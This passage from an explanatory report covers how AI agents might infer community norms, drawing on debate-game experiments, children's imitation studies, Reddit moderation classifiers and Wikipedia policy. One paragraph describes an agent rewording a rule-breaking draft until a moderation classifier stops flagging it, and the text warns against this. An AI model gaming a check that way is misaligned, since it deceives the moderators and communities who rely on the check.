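An agent in a real community has no list of 68 candidate rules and can't calculate how much each act would benefit each member. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the prior and judge whether behaviour complies with a norm stated in ordinary words. Language models can produce many plausible rules, but they seem much worse at learning from observation, since Li and colleagues found that agents learned from their own violations but not from other agents' violations or compliance.

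### A debate community with a hidden norm

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models could infer a norm in a group whose only punishment was refusing to talk. The group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of expert knowledge. Two established members, both running GPT-5 Nano, knew the norm and always followed it. The newcomer ran a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and nobody told it that a norm existed.

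The agents answered each question, then revised their answers over three rounds of debate. The members shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's latest message followed the norm, and otherwise replied "No response." Seeing the members' reasoning made the newcomer's answers more accurate, which gave it a practical reason to learn the norm. It was also instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage. Over 50 questions, it went from only watching the members to taking part every time.

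The researchers used 48 artificial norms so that a newcomer couldn't recall the right one from its training. They adapted 38 from ordinary writing instructions, such as including a § sign, using "true" exactly twice or ending with a farewell. The other ten used invented words. One required "drendal" in place of "and", and another required messages to begin and end with "snondle".

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, including what it had sent and received. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 0.3. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, made little difference. The memory contained evidence of the norm, but nothing prompted the model to look for a rule.

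Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate component that edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They compared four designs:

| Module | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Transcripts of members debating | Edits the draft to match the transcripts, without stating a rule |
| Infer then edit | Transcripts of members debating | States the norm in one or two sentences, then edits the draft to satisfy it |
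| Theory of mind | Messages from members and the newcomer | Records what the newcomer believes about the norm and what each member seems to believe, combines these into a hypothesis, then edits |
| Contrastive | Members' messages, and newcomer messages that met with refusal | Looks for what separates the two sets, checks its previous hypothesis for counterexamples, then edits |

Adding a module greatly improved norm-following overall. The direct edit module did best, following the norm in about 61% of messages on average, even though it never stated a rule. Stating the norm helped only if the model described it correctly, because a wrong description spoils every later edit. The infer-then-edit module followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B.

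More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. In a smaller test on six norms, Qwen3 8B with the theory of mind module followed the norm 20.0% of the time. Extending the module to cover what members thought the newcomer believed gave 21.1%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

Norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, had an average success rate of 61%, compared with 32% for those that required control over the whole message. Newcomers followed norms to use a word at least a certain number of times in 42% of messages, but norms to use it an exact number of times in only 17%. Some of these failures are probably due to execution, since a model can correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. It is harder to explain why, with the direct edit module, Qwen3 8B followed a norm to begin with "gramblix" 62%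 of the time, but an otherwise identical norm about "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time.

The modules' instructions make these results harder to interpret. The theory of mind module is told that the norm is a surface convention, such as a symbol or a piece of formatting, and that differences in length are irrelevant. This gives away much of the answer for most of the norms, but is misleading when the norm is a 30-word limit. The contrastive module is told to use plain text with no special characters when editing, although a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Some of its failures may therefore come from following this instruction. The newcomers' scores also don't show how often they would have complied by chance. Writing at least three paragraphs was among the most frequently followed norms, but many models do that anyway.

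### Copying habits along with the norm

In the experiments described so far, the researchers planted only one convention, the norm. Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members personal habits, drawn from the same list as the norms but never enforced. A newcomer now had to work out which of several odd behaviours earned a reply. The researchers measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied any of the personal habits.

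Newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The theory of mind and contrastive modules, which were designed to track sanctions, copied habits somewhat less. In one case, the theory of mind module correctly identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. It gave each a function, such as lightning bolts for paragraphs and stars for secondary points in lists. In another case, the contrastive module missed the norm and reported only a habit.

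A newcomer might reasonably copy everything when an extra star does no harm and leaving out the real norm means losing access to the discussion. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. They also gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing a sequence of alliterative sentences from A to Z, and setting out at least twelve numbered steps.

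Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply across nearly all the modules and models, whereas a selective newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best at learning norms, both fell by more than half. The drops were largest for the combinations that had over-imitated most in the earlier test, which suggests that they kept copying and ran out of space for the answer or the norm. An agent that behaved like this in a forum could fill its posts with other people's catchphrases and leave out the required tag.

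Copying by frequency also occurs outside laboratories. In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test found a public wiki they could edit and used it to share answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it could have seen beforehand. For 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round, an agent's chance of adopting a form rose almost in proportion to that form's share of earlier uses on the page.

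Copying others can be sensible if the copied behavior works, but language models' copying seems only loosely connected to their success. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) had groups search for the location with the highest payoff. Language-model agents copied each other more often than human participants did. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it did was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two kinds of agent that used Bayesian search methods.

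### What children copy

Children over-imitate too, so over-imitation alone doesn't show that language models are bad at learning norms. Wynn and colleagues argue that children are more selective than the models. On their reading of the research, children copy pointless actions because they take them to be norms, and copy less when there is another explanation for the actions or copying has major drawbacks.

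Preschoolers can discard steps that evidence shows are unnecessary. In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues showed 81 children a toy that played music after some sequences of three actions. The experimenter claimed not to know how it worked. Of the 27 children who saw the same three actions before the music every time, 20 repeated all three. Another 27 saw the first action vary while the last two stayed the same. Seven of them performed only the last two actions, which they had never seen on their own, compared with one child in the first group. The remaining 27 saw sequences that always ended with the same action and always produced music, and eight of them performed just that action.

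Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model in which the child starts out believing that few sequences will work and that adults don't include pointless steps. The second belief favours copying everything, until varied demonstrations show that some steps make no difference. It also explains why children in a second experiment copied the complete sequence more often from a knowledgeable teacher than from someone who didn't seem to know how the toy worked, since a teacher's extra steps are more likely to have a purpose.

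Those children were learning how a toy worked, which is different from learning what a group requires. But mistakes about cause and effect don't seem to explain all over-imitation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects that were easy to understand, and 62% of the children still copied at least one unnecessary action. Children who copied an action then rated it as more irrational than children who hadn't, so they apparently copied it despite knowing it was silly, as people do with many norms. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) similarly relate over-imitation to children's general ability to interpret other people's actions as rational.

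The evidence on copying that has a downside is less favourable to Wynn and colleagues' comparison. *Do children imitate even when it is costly?* (Zhao, Fong and colleagues, 2023) lists five studies in which children copied less faithfully when copying had a downside, and two in which they still over-imitated. The downsides ranged from losing a competition to destroying someone else's belongings.

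In Zhao and colleagues' own experiment, children aged four to six watched an adult build a small tower from five marshmallows and some sticks, then take only the marshmallow on top. The children could take home any marshmallows they collected. Over two trials, those who had seen the demonstration reproduced about 18 of the 24 scored actions, while a comparison group who had seen no demonstration performed about three. Among children who heard that the aim was to build a tower, 14% collected all ten marshmallows, compared with 40% of the comparison group. Children who copied the tower could still take it apart afterwards to get the marshmallows, and some did, especially if they had heard that the aim was to collect marshmallows.

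Children are therefore not reliably selective when copying has a large downside, so they differ less from language models than Wynn and colleagues suggest. The toy experiment is a better comparison. Some children in it used differences between demonstrations to drop unnecessary steps. The newcomers in the debate community had similar evidence, because one member's habit was usually missing from the other's messages, but they made little use of it.

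### Separating a rule from a habit

Before an agent decides that every message needs a star, it should search for messages without one that members accepted. Wynn and colleagues included this check by prompting two of their modules to test whether every message from a member satisfies the hypothesis and every message from the newcomer violates it. A habit peculiar to one member should fail this test, but the modules still copied such habits. It may therefore be safer to have the agent count the exceptions with a program than to ask a model whether it noticed any. A coding agent can run the same kind of search over a project's source code.

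A single counterexample is weak evidence against a rule where moderators miss most breaches, and some habits have no counterexamples because everybody shares them. If all the members of a forum sign off with "cheers", an agent can't tell from their posts whether the sign-off is required. It needs to see how the group reacts to someone who leaves it out. Wynn and colleagues propose the right question about any suspected norm: "would this response have been sanctioned without behavior X?"

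When removed posts share two features, an agent can often work out which one led to the removals by looking at posts that have only one of them. Suppose moderators have removed several posts that contained a link and had no tag. The agent should compare removal rates for tagged posts with links and untagged posts without them. If moderators removed 2 of 200 tagged posts with links and 20 of 200 untagged posts without them, the missing tag is the more likely cause. This comparison works even when moderators miss most breaches, provided they miss both kinds about equally often. It can still mislead if untagged posts tend to come from new accounts and moderators are removing posts because the accounts are new.

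If the record contains no suitable comparison, the agent could leave out one feature and see what happens. In the debate community, a newcomer that kept the lightning bolt and dropped the star would have found out in one round whether the star mattered, and a wrong guess would have wasted only one exchange. In a real forum, the agent might be banned, and other people would have to clean up after the experiment.

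Finally, the agent should state where the rule applies and what the exceptions are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's format is a useful model because it requires the learner to specify who must act, in what circumstances and by when. "Clean the river" would have left the newcomer unsure whether farmers had to do it, or whether a little dirt was enough to require it.

Considering exceptions can also explain evidence that otherwise makes no sense. In the strictly moderated forum, twenty self-promoting posts survived and one disappeared. A total ban can't plausibly explain the survivors, and if the forum allows self-promotion, the removal must have been an accident. But if established members wrote the twenty posts and a new account wrote the other, a ban that applies only to new accounts predicts the whole pattern, and fits it 900 times better than "allowed" does. Even if the agent initially thought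 this rule a hundred times less likely than "allowed", it would now favour the rule by 9 to 1.

An agent can always invent an exception that fits the record. The removed post might also have been the only one written at night, or the only one that linked to a shop, and a rule about either would explain the record equally well. The agent should therefore test its rule on cases it didn't use to form it, such as other posts by new accounts. Until then, it might record the rule as "new accounts probably can't promote their own sites here, but established members can", and note that this is based on a single removal and that it hasn't seen a new account link to anyone else's site.

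## Forums: predicting what a community's moderators will remove

Moderators of a large forum make thousands of decisions, far more than an agent can compare case by case. An agent could instead check its draft with a community-specific classifier, a model trained or prompted to predict what that community's moderators would remove. Researchers usually build these classifiers to help moderators. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar tool for people, which would point out likely breaches as they write and suggest changes, like a spell-checker.

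A classifier's mistakes have different consequences in these two uses. If it wrongly flags a comment for a moderator, the moderator reads the comment and leaves it up. If it wrongly flags an agent's draft, the agent may hold back something useful. If it misses a breach in the draft, the agent breaks the rule.

### From pooled classifiers to models that read the rules

Crossmod, a 2019 system, pooled the classifiers of many subreddits. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes it as a way to help moderators whose communities had too little data to train their own model. Pooling works best for macro norms, on which nearly all the classifiers agree, and is much less useful to a newcomer trying to learn local norms.

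In 2021, Park and colleagues released NormVio, a dataset that links removed comments to the rules they broke. The researchers searched the 100,000 most popular subreddits for replies in which a moderator cited a rule by number or quoted it, then looked up the removed comment in an archive. NormVio contains about 51,000 conversations from 3,200 subreddits. About 20,000 end in a removed comment, and the rest are unmoderated conversations from the same posts.

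The researchers trained classifiers to detect nine types of breach. Putting the subreddit's name before each comment improved the results for every type, raising F1 by 8 points for incivility. Some of the improvement came from learning how each community labels its removals. For example, r/classicwow has a rule about civility but none about harassment, so its moderators cite the civility rule when they remove harassing comments. A classifier given the subreddit's name can learn which label to use, but an agent would have to delete the insult from its own comment under either rule.

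Whether moderators remove a comment can also depend on the conversation before it. One removed comment in NormVio offers a link "if you need it". It was probably an advertisement, because the same person had just asked where to buy the product, but it looks helpful when read alone. An agent should check its draft together with the messages before it.

Around 2023, researchers began putting a community's rules into a language model's prompt instead of training a new model for each forum. Early results were uneven. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had precision or recall below 70% for half of the rules in r/AskHistorians.

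### Scoring phrases in each subreddit

A classifier's verdict is more useful to an agent if it shows which part of the draft caused the problem. Kim and colleagues designed a model that can score short phrases as well as whole comments. They trained a separate copy for each subreddit, as follows:

1. They took a comment that moderators had either removed or kept, and cut out a random run of words. From "You asked a stupid question", for instance, they might cut "stupid".
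2. BERT, a small language model, scored the cut words on their own and then scored the rest of the comment, with a gap where the words had been. Each time, it produced one score for "removed" and one for "kept".
3. They added the two sets of scores and converted the totals into a probability of removal.
4. They adjusted the model to bring this probability closer to what the moderators had done.

If t₁ is the cut text, t₂ is the remainder and s is the model's pair of scores, the prediction is:

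P(removed | comment) = softmax(s(t₁) + s(t₂))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the cut falls in a different place each time, the model has to learn how much each fragment contributes. After training, the researchers could enter a phrase by itself and read off softmax(s(phrase)).

They collected phrases of up to nine words or word fragments from comments in 60 subreddits and scored each phrase in every subreddit. These are some of the results:

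| Phrase | Average of all subreddits | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

A word can score highly even if moderators haven't banned it. "Russian" scores highly in r/politics because members used it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. If an agent can find out what the removed comments were like, it could safely ignore the warning when its draft mentions a Russian novelist.

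Kim and colleagues also compared several ways of classifying whole comments, testing them on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. The table reports AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen removed comment higher than a randomly chosen kept one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | What it had to go on | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Training on that subreddit's removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
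| BERT | Training on pooled removals from 60 subreddits | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT | The subreddit's name and rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | The comment alone | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Local training gave by far the best results. Even when given the rules, ChatGPT scored barely above 0.67, the score a program would get on such balanced data by flagging everything. The pooled model scored lower partly because it had no training data from 37 of the 97 subreddits.

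Kim and colleagues suggest that the rules didn't help ChatGPT because moderators' criteria often can't be inferred from them. However, ChatGPT's task also changed between the two prompts. When given only the community's name, it had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, but once the rules were included, it had to decide whether they prohibited it. ChatGPT may also have been given the wrong rules, because the comments date from 2016 and 2017 and Reddit's API supplies only current rules. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents gain nothing from reading the rules.

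The gap between local training and general knowledge was especially large in r/fantasyfootball, a forum about a game in which people pick imaginary teams of real players. The locally trained model had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.32 for ChatGPT when given the subreddit's name and 0.48 when given its rules. Phrases such as "thinking about starting" and "should I use" strongly predicted removal. People use these harmless-sounding phrases to ask which players to pick for their own teams, and the forum has a rule against individual threads about a member's own team or league.

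An agent that saw these scores would know that its question was risky, but not what to do about it. The same question might be welcome in a thread set aside for such requests. Kim and colleagues couldn't check this, because their data don't show which thread a comment came from. After seeing the warning, the agent would still have to look for the rule and then for the right thread.

In r/Games, the model learned criteria that are harder to find in any rule. Game titles and company names scored highly, and the researchers found that moderators had often removed comments criticising game companies. Place names such as "Utah" also scored highly, apparently because the moderators were strict about off-topic remarks.

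Some phrases may score high only because of how the researchers assembled the data. The removed comments come from an 11-month period, but the kept ones come only from October and November 2016. A phrase about an event in February 2017 could score high merely because the data includes no kept comments from that month. Before relying on a phrase's score, an agent should check whether kept comments from the same period also use the phrase.

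### What a flag means when most comments are acceptable

A classifier's precision is higher on a balanced test set than in a forum where most comments are acceptable. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the comments that moderators would remove and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 400 comments correctly and 50 wrongly, so its precision is 89%.

Out of 1,000 comments at Reddit's usual removal rate of 5%, the same classifier flags 40 of the 50 that moderators would remove and 95 of the other 950. Its precision is 40/135, or about 30%. In general:

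precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

If moderators would remove 5% of comments, the classifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1% to reach 80% precision with the same recall.

An agent also needs to know how risky a draft is when the classifier doesn't flag it:

| Share of drafts that moderators would remove | Chance of removal if flagged | Chance of removal if not flagged |
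|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |

The classifier is useful even when only 5% of posts are removed, because a flagged draft is about 25 times as likely to be removed as an unflagged one. But most flagged drafts would still be acceptable, so a flag is a good reason to reread the rules and look for similar posts rather than give up on the draft.

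Which row applies depends on the agent. A newcomer that doesn't understand the forum may break its rules much more often than established members do. An agent could estimate how often it breaks them from earlier drafts that moderators or other members have judged. Until it has such a record, it would be unwise to assume that it breaks rules as rarely as the average member.

A balanced dataset, with equal numbers of removed and kept comments, can make a norm look stronger than it is. In 16% of the subreddits that Kim and colleagues studied, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word "mod". In a forum where moderators remove 5% of all comments, a 90% removal rate in the balanced dataset corresponds to an actual rate of only about 32%. The researchers also wrote 50 neutral comments mentioning "mod" with help from language models, and 16 of 60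 classifiers flagged every one. An agent that trusted those classifiers might never ask a moderator for permission, even though that is often the most sensible thing for a newcomer to do.

The agent can also spoil the check by rewording a draft until it passes. Suppose a draft breaks a rule, and the classifier has a 20% chance of missing the breach in each reworded version. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions will pass is 67%. That version would still contain whatever the moderators object to. The agent should first decide what is wrong with the draft, then change that.

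### Identifying the rule that a comment breaks

An agent can correct a draft more easily if it knows which rule the draft breaks. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a test of this ability from 13,371 violations in 1,989 Reddit communities, covering 2,885 rules and nine languages. They used a language model to match about nine million moderator comments to rules with similar meanings. A second model then checked that the moderator was announcing a violation and not just discussing the rule.

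Each violating comment was paired with one from the same discussion that had drawn no response from moderators. Models judged the two comments separately, choosing from a list of all the community's rules plus "No rules broken". A model that always chose "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did only slightly better, with 57.7%. It recognised 72.1% of the acceptable comments but chose the correct rule for only 43.3% of the violations. Giving it the discussion, the original post and who wrote what, rather than the comment alone, raised its accuracy by less than three percentage points. The smaller Qwen models, which anyone can download, scored close to 50% or lower.

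Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes wouldn't matter to an agent checking a draft. In a discussion about a hotel in r/santamonica, one person told another, "You must work for Dell", and called Dell an obscene name. The moderators had applied a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other members, which counted as a wrong answer but would still have been a useful warning.

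The false alarms are more serious, since GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 28% of acceptable comments. If 5% of comments were violations, only 16% of the comments it flagged would be violations, even if it caught every one. It might do better on ordinary comments, because the acceptable comments in PluRule are unusually difficult. Kachwala and colleagues chose them to share as much of the discussion as possible with the violation and, among similar candidates, preferred those that voters had scored low.

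GPT-5.2 was 69% accurate on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments. It would have done better on the last two by never flagging anything. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models handle universal norms better than local ones, but their data give this limited support. The correlation between how widespread a type of rule was and how well models detected violations of it was weak, and statistically significant for only one model. The gap may also arise because an insult is visible in the comment itself, while recognising low effort requires knowing what the community considers worthwhile.

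GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, so its results may understate what current ones can do.

### Adding past decisions to the written rules

Mazzoni and Failla produced newer PluRule scores in October 2026 by testing Jev and Laya, two "System One Models". These models read ordinary text, as a language model does, but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. The test also measured the value of written rules separately from that of precedents, which are past cases together with the moderators' decisions.

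In the main comparison, each model chose from the community's complete list of rules plus "No rules broken". It judged comments first with the rules alone, then with five precedents as well, which were the past comments from the same subreddit closest in meaning to the one being judged. The comparison also covered HateModerate, an existing dataset that sorts its examples under 41 categories of Facebook's hate-speech policy. The table gives the percentage of comments for which each model chose exactly the right answer.

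| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest PluRule communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents helped Jev in all three tests. In the six large communities, it chose the correct rule for 62.3% of violations with precedents, compared with 37.1% without them. It continued to recognise about 68% of acceptable comments, so it wasn't simply flagging more comments. Laya gained little from precedents on PluRule and did slightly worse with them in the large communities, so they don't necessarily help a model.

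The gain was probably smaller on the full test set because the models had too few precedents. The six large communities each had between 687 and 1,583 pairs of comments to draw on. In the full test, the models could use only cases from PluRule's training set, which contains nothing from 1,128 of the 1,989 communities, so about two in five test pairs had no precedent.

Precedents alone helped less than the overall accuracy suggests. When Jev had no written rules and could choose only from rules that appeared in the precedents, its accuracy on the full test set was 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's. But it chose the correct rule for only 26.5% of violations. With so few rules to choose from, it usually answered "No rules broken", which is correct for half the cases in this test. An agent that relied only on similar past cases would also miss rules that none of those cases involved.

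Mazzoni and Failla didn't test whether precedents would help GPT-5.2 or another general-purpose language model. An agent could easily try the method by searching a forum's record for decisions about the text most similar to its draft and reading them alongside the rules. The agent should use decisions from that forum, because moderators elsewhere may treat similar wording differently.

Jev also gave a confidence level for each answer, which was fairly informative. With rules and precedents, it was at least 80% confident in 41% of its answers on the full test set, and 67.6% of those were correct, compared with 53.6% overall. An agent could use confidence levels like these to decide which drafts to check more closely, but it shouldn't take them literally, since about a third of the answers given with at least 80% confidence were wrong.

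### Forums without a record of removals

A new forum has no removals to train a model on, and many older ones have too few. Samory and colleagues designed ModQ for this situation. It takes a comment and the community's rules and picks the rule that best applies, instead of learning a fixed set of violations. It runs on a small language model, so volunteers could afford to use it.

One version, ModQ-Select, scores the comment against each rule and chooses the rule with the highest score. The other, ModQ-Extract, marks the relevant passage in the rules. To stop ModQ-Extract from memorising, for example, that rule 3 is usually the answer, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules during training. They also deleted a rule at random each time, sometimes the correct one.

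Part of the data came from Lemmy, an alternative to Reddit that publishes its moderation logs. The logs contain the removed comment, the moderator's reason and the community's description at the time, which usually includes its rules. The training data can therefore pair a comment with the rules that applied when it was removed, instead of a later version. The Lemmy dataset contains 40,534 comments from 413 communities.

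ModQ performed worse when Samory and colleagues tested it on 20 communities left out of its training, but it still did better than earlier systems in nearly all categories. ModQ-Select did particularly well on incivility, trolling and off-topic comments. The results were similar for 20 rules left out of training. Some knowledge of how moderators apply rules therefore carries over to new communities, and a newcomer could start from it until it has local evidence.

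On familiar Lemmy communities, ModQ-Select separated acceptable from removed comments with an F1 of 0.86 to 0.87. The tests differ too much to compare this with GPT-5.2's much lower result on PluRule. The acceptable Lemmy comments were sampled at random from the same communities, and many were probably easy to tell apart from violations. Moderators had also removed nearly half of the comments in the dataset, so ModQ's precision would be lower in an ordinary forum, where removals are rarer.

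ModQ-Select's most common error was classifying a violation as acceptable, especially under rules about civility, content and formatting. Samory and colleagues consider this caution about flagging posts potentially desirable in a tool for moderators, who can still find the violation themselves. It is less desirable for an agent, which might take a missed violation as permission to post.

Reading the current rules also protects an agent against changes it could not predict from past removals. In October 2026, *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reported a new ban that a classifier trained on the forum's earlier decisions would have missed.

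### Missed breaches and moderators who disagree

A classifier trained on removals learns from moderators' mistakes as well as their standards. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the comments NormVio treats as acceptable can include breaches that moderators missed, and that moderators' biases may affect which comments they remove. PluRule has the same weakness because it treats comments that drew no response as acceptable.

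When moderators miss breaches, a good classifier can look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments break a rule, but moderators notice and remove only 50. A classifier that flagged exactly the 100 rule-breaking comments would have a precision of only 50% if researchers measured it against the removals. A classifier that predicted the removals perfectly would score higher, even though it missed half the breaches.

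An agent that wants to predict whether a post will stay up should therefore learn from removals, including any pattern in what moderators overlook. An agent that wants to follow the rules needs to know what moderators would have done if they had read every comment, so it should rely more on removals with a stated reason than on comments that merely stayed up.

Datasets built from moderators' stated reasons also have gaps. Kachwala and colleagues point out that PluRule underrepresents communities whose moderators remove comments without explanation, as well as serious offences, which moderators often remove the same way. PluRule also matches violations from as long ago as 2005 to rules from November 2025, so some of its answers may cite a rule that didn't exist when the moderator acted.

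Moderators also disagree with each other. Samory and colleagues note that even expert teams differ over whether a comment breaks a rule, but none of these studies measures how often. The closest figure comes from Kachwala and colleagues, who had three people read 100 explanations written by moderators and choose the rule each one referred to. All three agreed in 85 cases, two agreed in 12, and in three there was no majority. Deciding from the comment alone is presumably harder.

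Disagreement among moderators limits how accurate any classifier can be. If one comment in ten has an even chance of removal depending on which moderator sees it, the best possible classifier will still get one comment in twenty wrong. No model can reliably predict whether an agent's draft will be removed if it is one of these disputed comments. If moderators removed some similar comments and kept others, more data from the same moderators may not settle the question, but asking one of them might.

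For the same reason, near-perfect scores are somewhat suspect. In *GASTON*, Wloch, Hebert and colleagues (2026) report an F1 of 0.97 on NormVio for a model that combines a comment's text with information about its author and community, compared with 0.70 for BERT, which used only the text. They attribute the improvement to community context. But when they replaced their way of representing communities with one based on an older model's method, F1 fell to 0.75, even though the older model had scored 0.96. This makes it hard to tell what produced the high scores.

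The added information about authors and communities may have contained traces of the removals. The researchers retrieved it from Reddit after the moderators had acted, and the paper doesn't report a test for such leaks. Even if the score is sound, an agent with a new account couldn't expect the same accuracy, because it would have no history for the model to use.

### Communities that tolerate abuse

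A classifier can also learn a community's standards too well. Wloch and colleagues describe this problem in OMCA, a 2023 model that represents each community by the average of its posts. If most posts are hostile, a hateful comment will be close to the average and look normal.

One example is r/TumblrInAction, a forum known for extreme hostility to progressive politics, which Reddit later banned for breaking its hate-speech policy. The dataset labelled several comments from the forum as hateful, including some with slurs. GASTON also classified them as hateful, but OMCA did not.

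GASTON represents a community by its members instead of its posts. Before processing any text, it learns which communities share members, so a forum whose members are also active in hostile communities is represented as similar to those communities. The model is then more likely to classify an ambiguous comment from such a forum as hateful.

Wloch and colleagues take this as evidence that their model resists the influence of extreme communities, but three examples from one forum are weak support. At least one of the labels is also debatable, because although the comment contains a slur, the commenter says they would understand a partner's reaction and objects only to outright hatred of transgender people. Judging comments by neighbouring comments could also make a person who joins a hostile forum to argue against its members look more hateful.

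The example still shows why an agent should check whether a comment is acceptable separately from whether moderators would remove it. OMCA's answer could have been a good prediction of what r/TumblrInAction's moderators would leave up, but it was a poor indication of whether the comments were hateful. The comments might also have broken Reddit's site-wide policy, which applied whether or not the forum's moderators enforced it. An agent can use a local classifier to learn what a forum restricts, but a low predicted chance of removal should never override the site's policy or the agent's own standards.

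### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is starting to use its own language models to enforce written rules. Android Authority (2026) reported in August that Reddit's new Rules Hub judges posts and comments by the intent of a subreddit's rule, whereas AutoModerator usually matches patterns. Reddit has tested Rules Hub in about 700 communities and plans to offer it more widely later in 2026.

According to Reddit's announcement, quoted in Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it removes a violation, filters it or sends it to them for review. They can also preview its effects before turning it on and read logs of what it does. Reddit intends Rules Hub to replace AutoModerator's enforcement tools, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the company won't change existing arrangements until it has tested the replacements with moderators.

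In a forum that uses Rules Hub, the wording of the rules should become a better guide to what gets removed. An agent could consider what each rule is meant to prevent instead of guessing which words a filter will catch. An insult reworded to avoid a banned term should also be less likely to stay up.

If the system checks every comment and catches most breaches, a comment that stays up will be much stronger evidence that its content is allowed. This would apply only to the rules that moderators have chosen to automate, and would depend on how accurately the system interprets them. If it raises false alarms as often as GPT-5.2 did on PluRule, and moderators let it remove comments without review, many removals will reflect the system's mistakes instead of the community's standards, and an agent that learns from those removals will copy the mistakes.

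A forum's older removals may become less useful after such a change, because people and keyword filters made those decisions under different conditions. If an agent can find out when the moderators turned the system on, it should keep removals from before and after that date separate.

Rules Hub can enforce only written rules. The r/Games moderators, for example, object to complaints about game companies, but a person would still have to notice each one unless the moderators wrote a rule against them. Some moderators may write down their unwritten rules now that a plain-language rule is enough to automate enforcement.

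## Wikipedia: written policy and how editors apply it

Small forums often give a newcomer too few written rules to go on, whereas Wikipedia's editors have published long policies with tutorials and worked examples. An agent can read them all before its first edit, but it still has to infer from what editors do how they interpret the policies, which policy they put first when two conflict, and which breaches they act on.

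Wikipedia's policy on neutral point of view includes instructions not to state opinions as facts and to indicate how prominent opposing views are. Editors can still argue for years about how to apply it. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the article about clean coal technology, in which editors produced 142 rewrites of 39 facts over three years. It also cites an estimate that 40% of Wikipedia edits go towards coordination between editors.

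### Policies, guidelines, essays and consensus

Wikipedia's rules come in layers, which differ in how strongly they bind an editor:

| Layer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Editors expect everyone to follow it | Neutral point of view |
| Guideline | Editors should generally follow it, but exceptions may apply | Limits on text from language models |
| Essay | Advice with no formal force | Advice on the risks of language models |
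| Talk-page consensus | Settles a question about one article until editors agree otherwise | Whether the article has a summary panel |

An agent should read Wikipedia's essays even though they aren't binding. The essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. That helps explain why editors might object to a batch of hasty edits even if each one complies with policy.

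Editors often settle site-wide questions through a request for comment, an open discussion of a proposal. In an opinion piece in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Dutch editor Lodewijk writes that 150 participants is a meaningful turnout on English Wikipedia. One experienced editor may then have to work out what 200 comments agreed on. Lodewijk also reports that many policies date from the early 2000s, because editors find it easier to add a rule than to rethink one. If so, practice can move far from written policies that nobody has managed to rewrite. Lodewijk's own experience, however, is mainly with the Dutch edition.

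Enforcement has changed too, according to Ryan McGrady's study of more than 20 million entries in English Wikipedia's block log from 2004 to 2024, summarised in the same issue of The Signpost. Apart from automatic blocks on open proxies (servers that hide a user's address), administrators' blocks have become longer and their stated reasons vaguer, such as "disruption". An agent that reads "disruption" in the log has to look at the blocked account's edits and the warnings on its talk page to find out what the administrator objected to.

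### What an agent can read before editing

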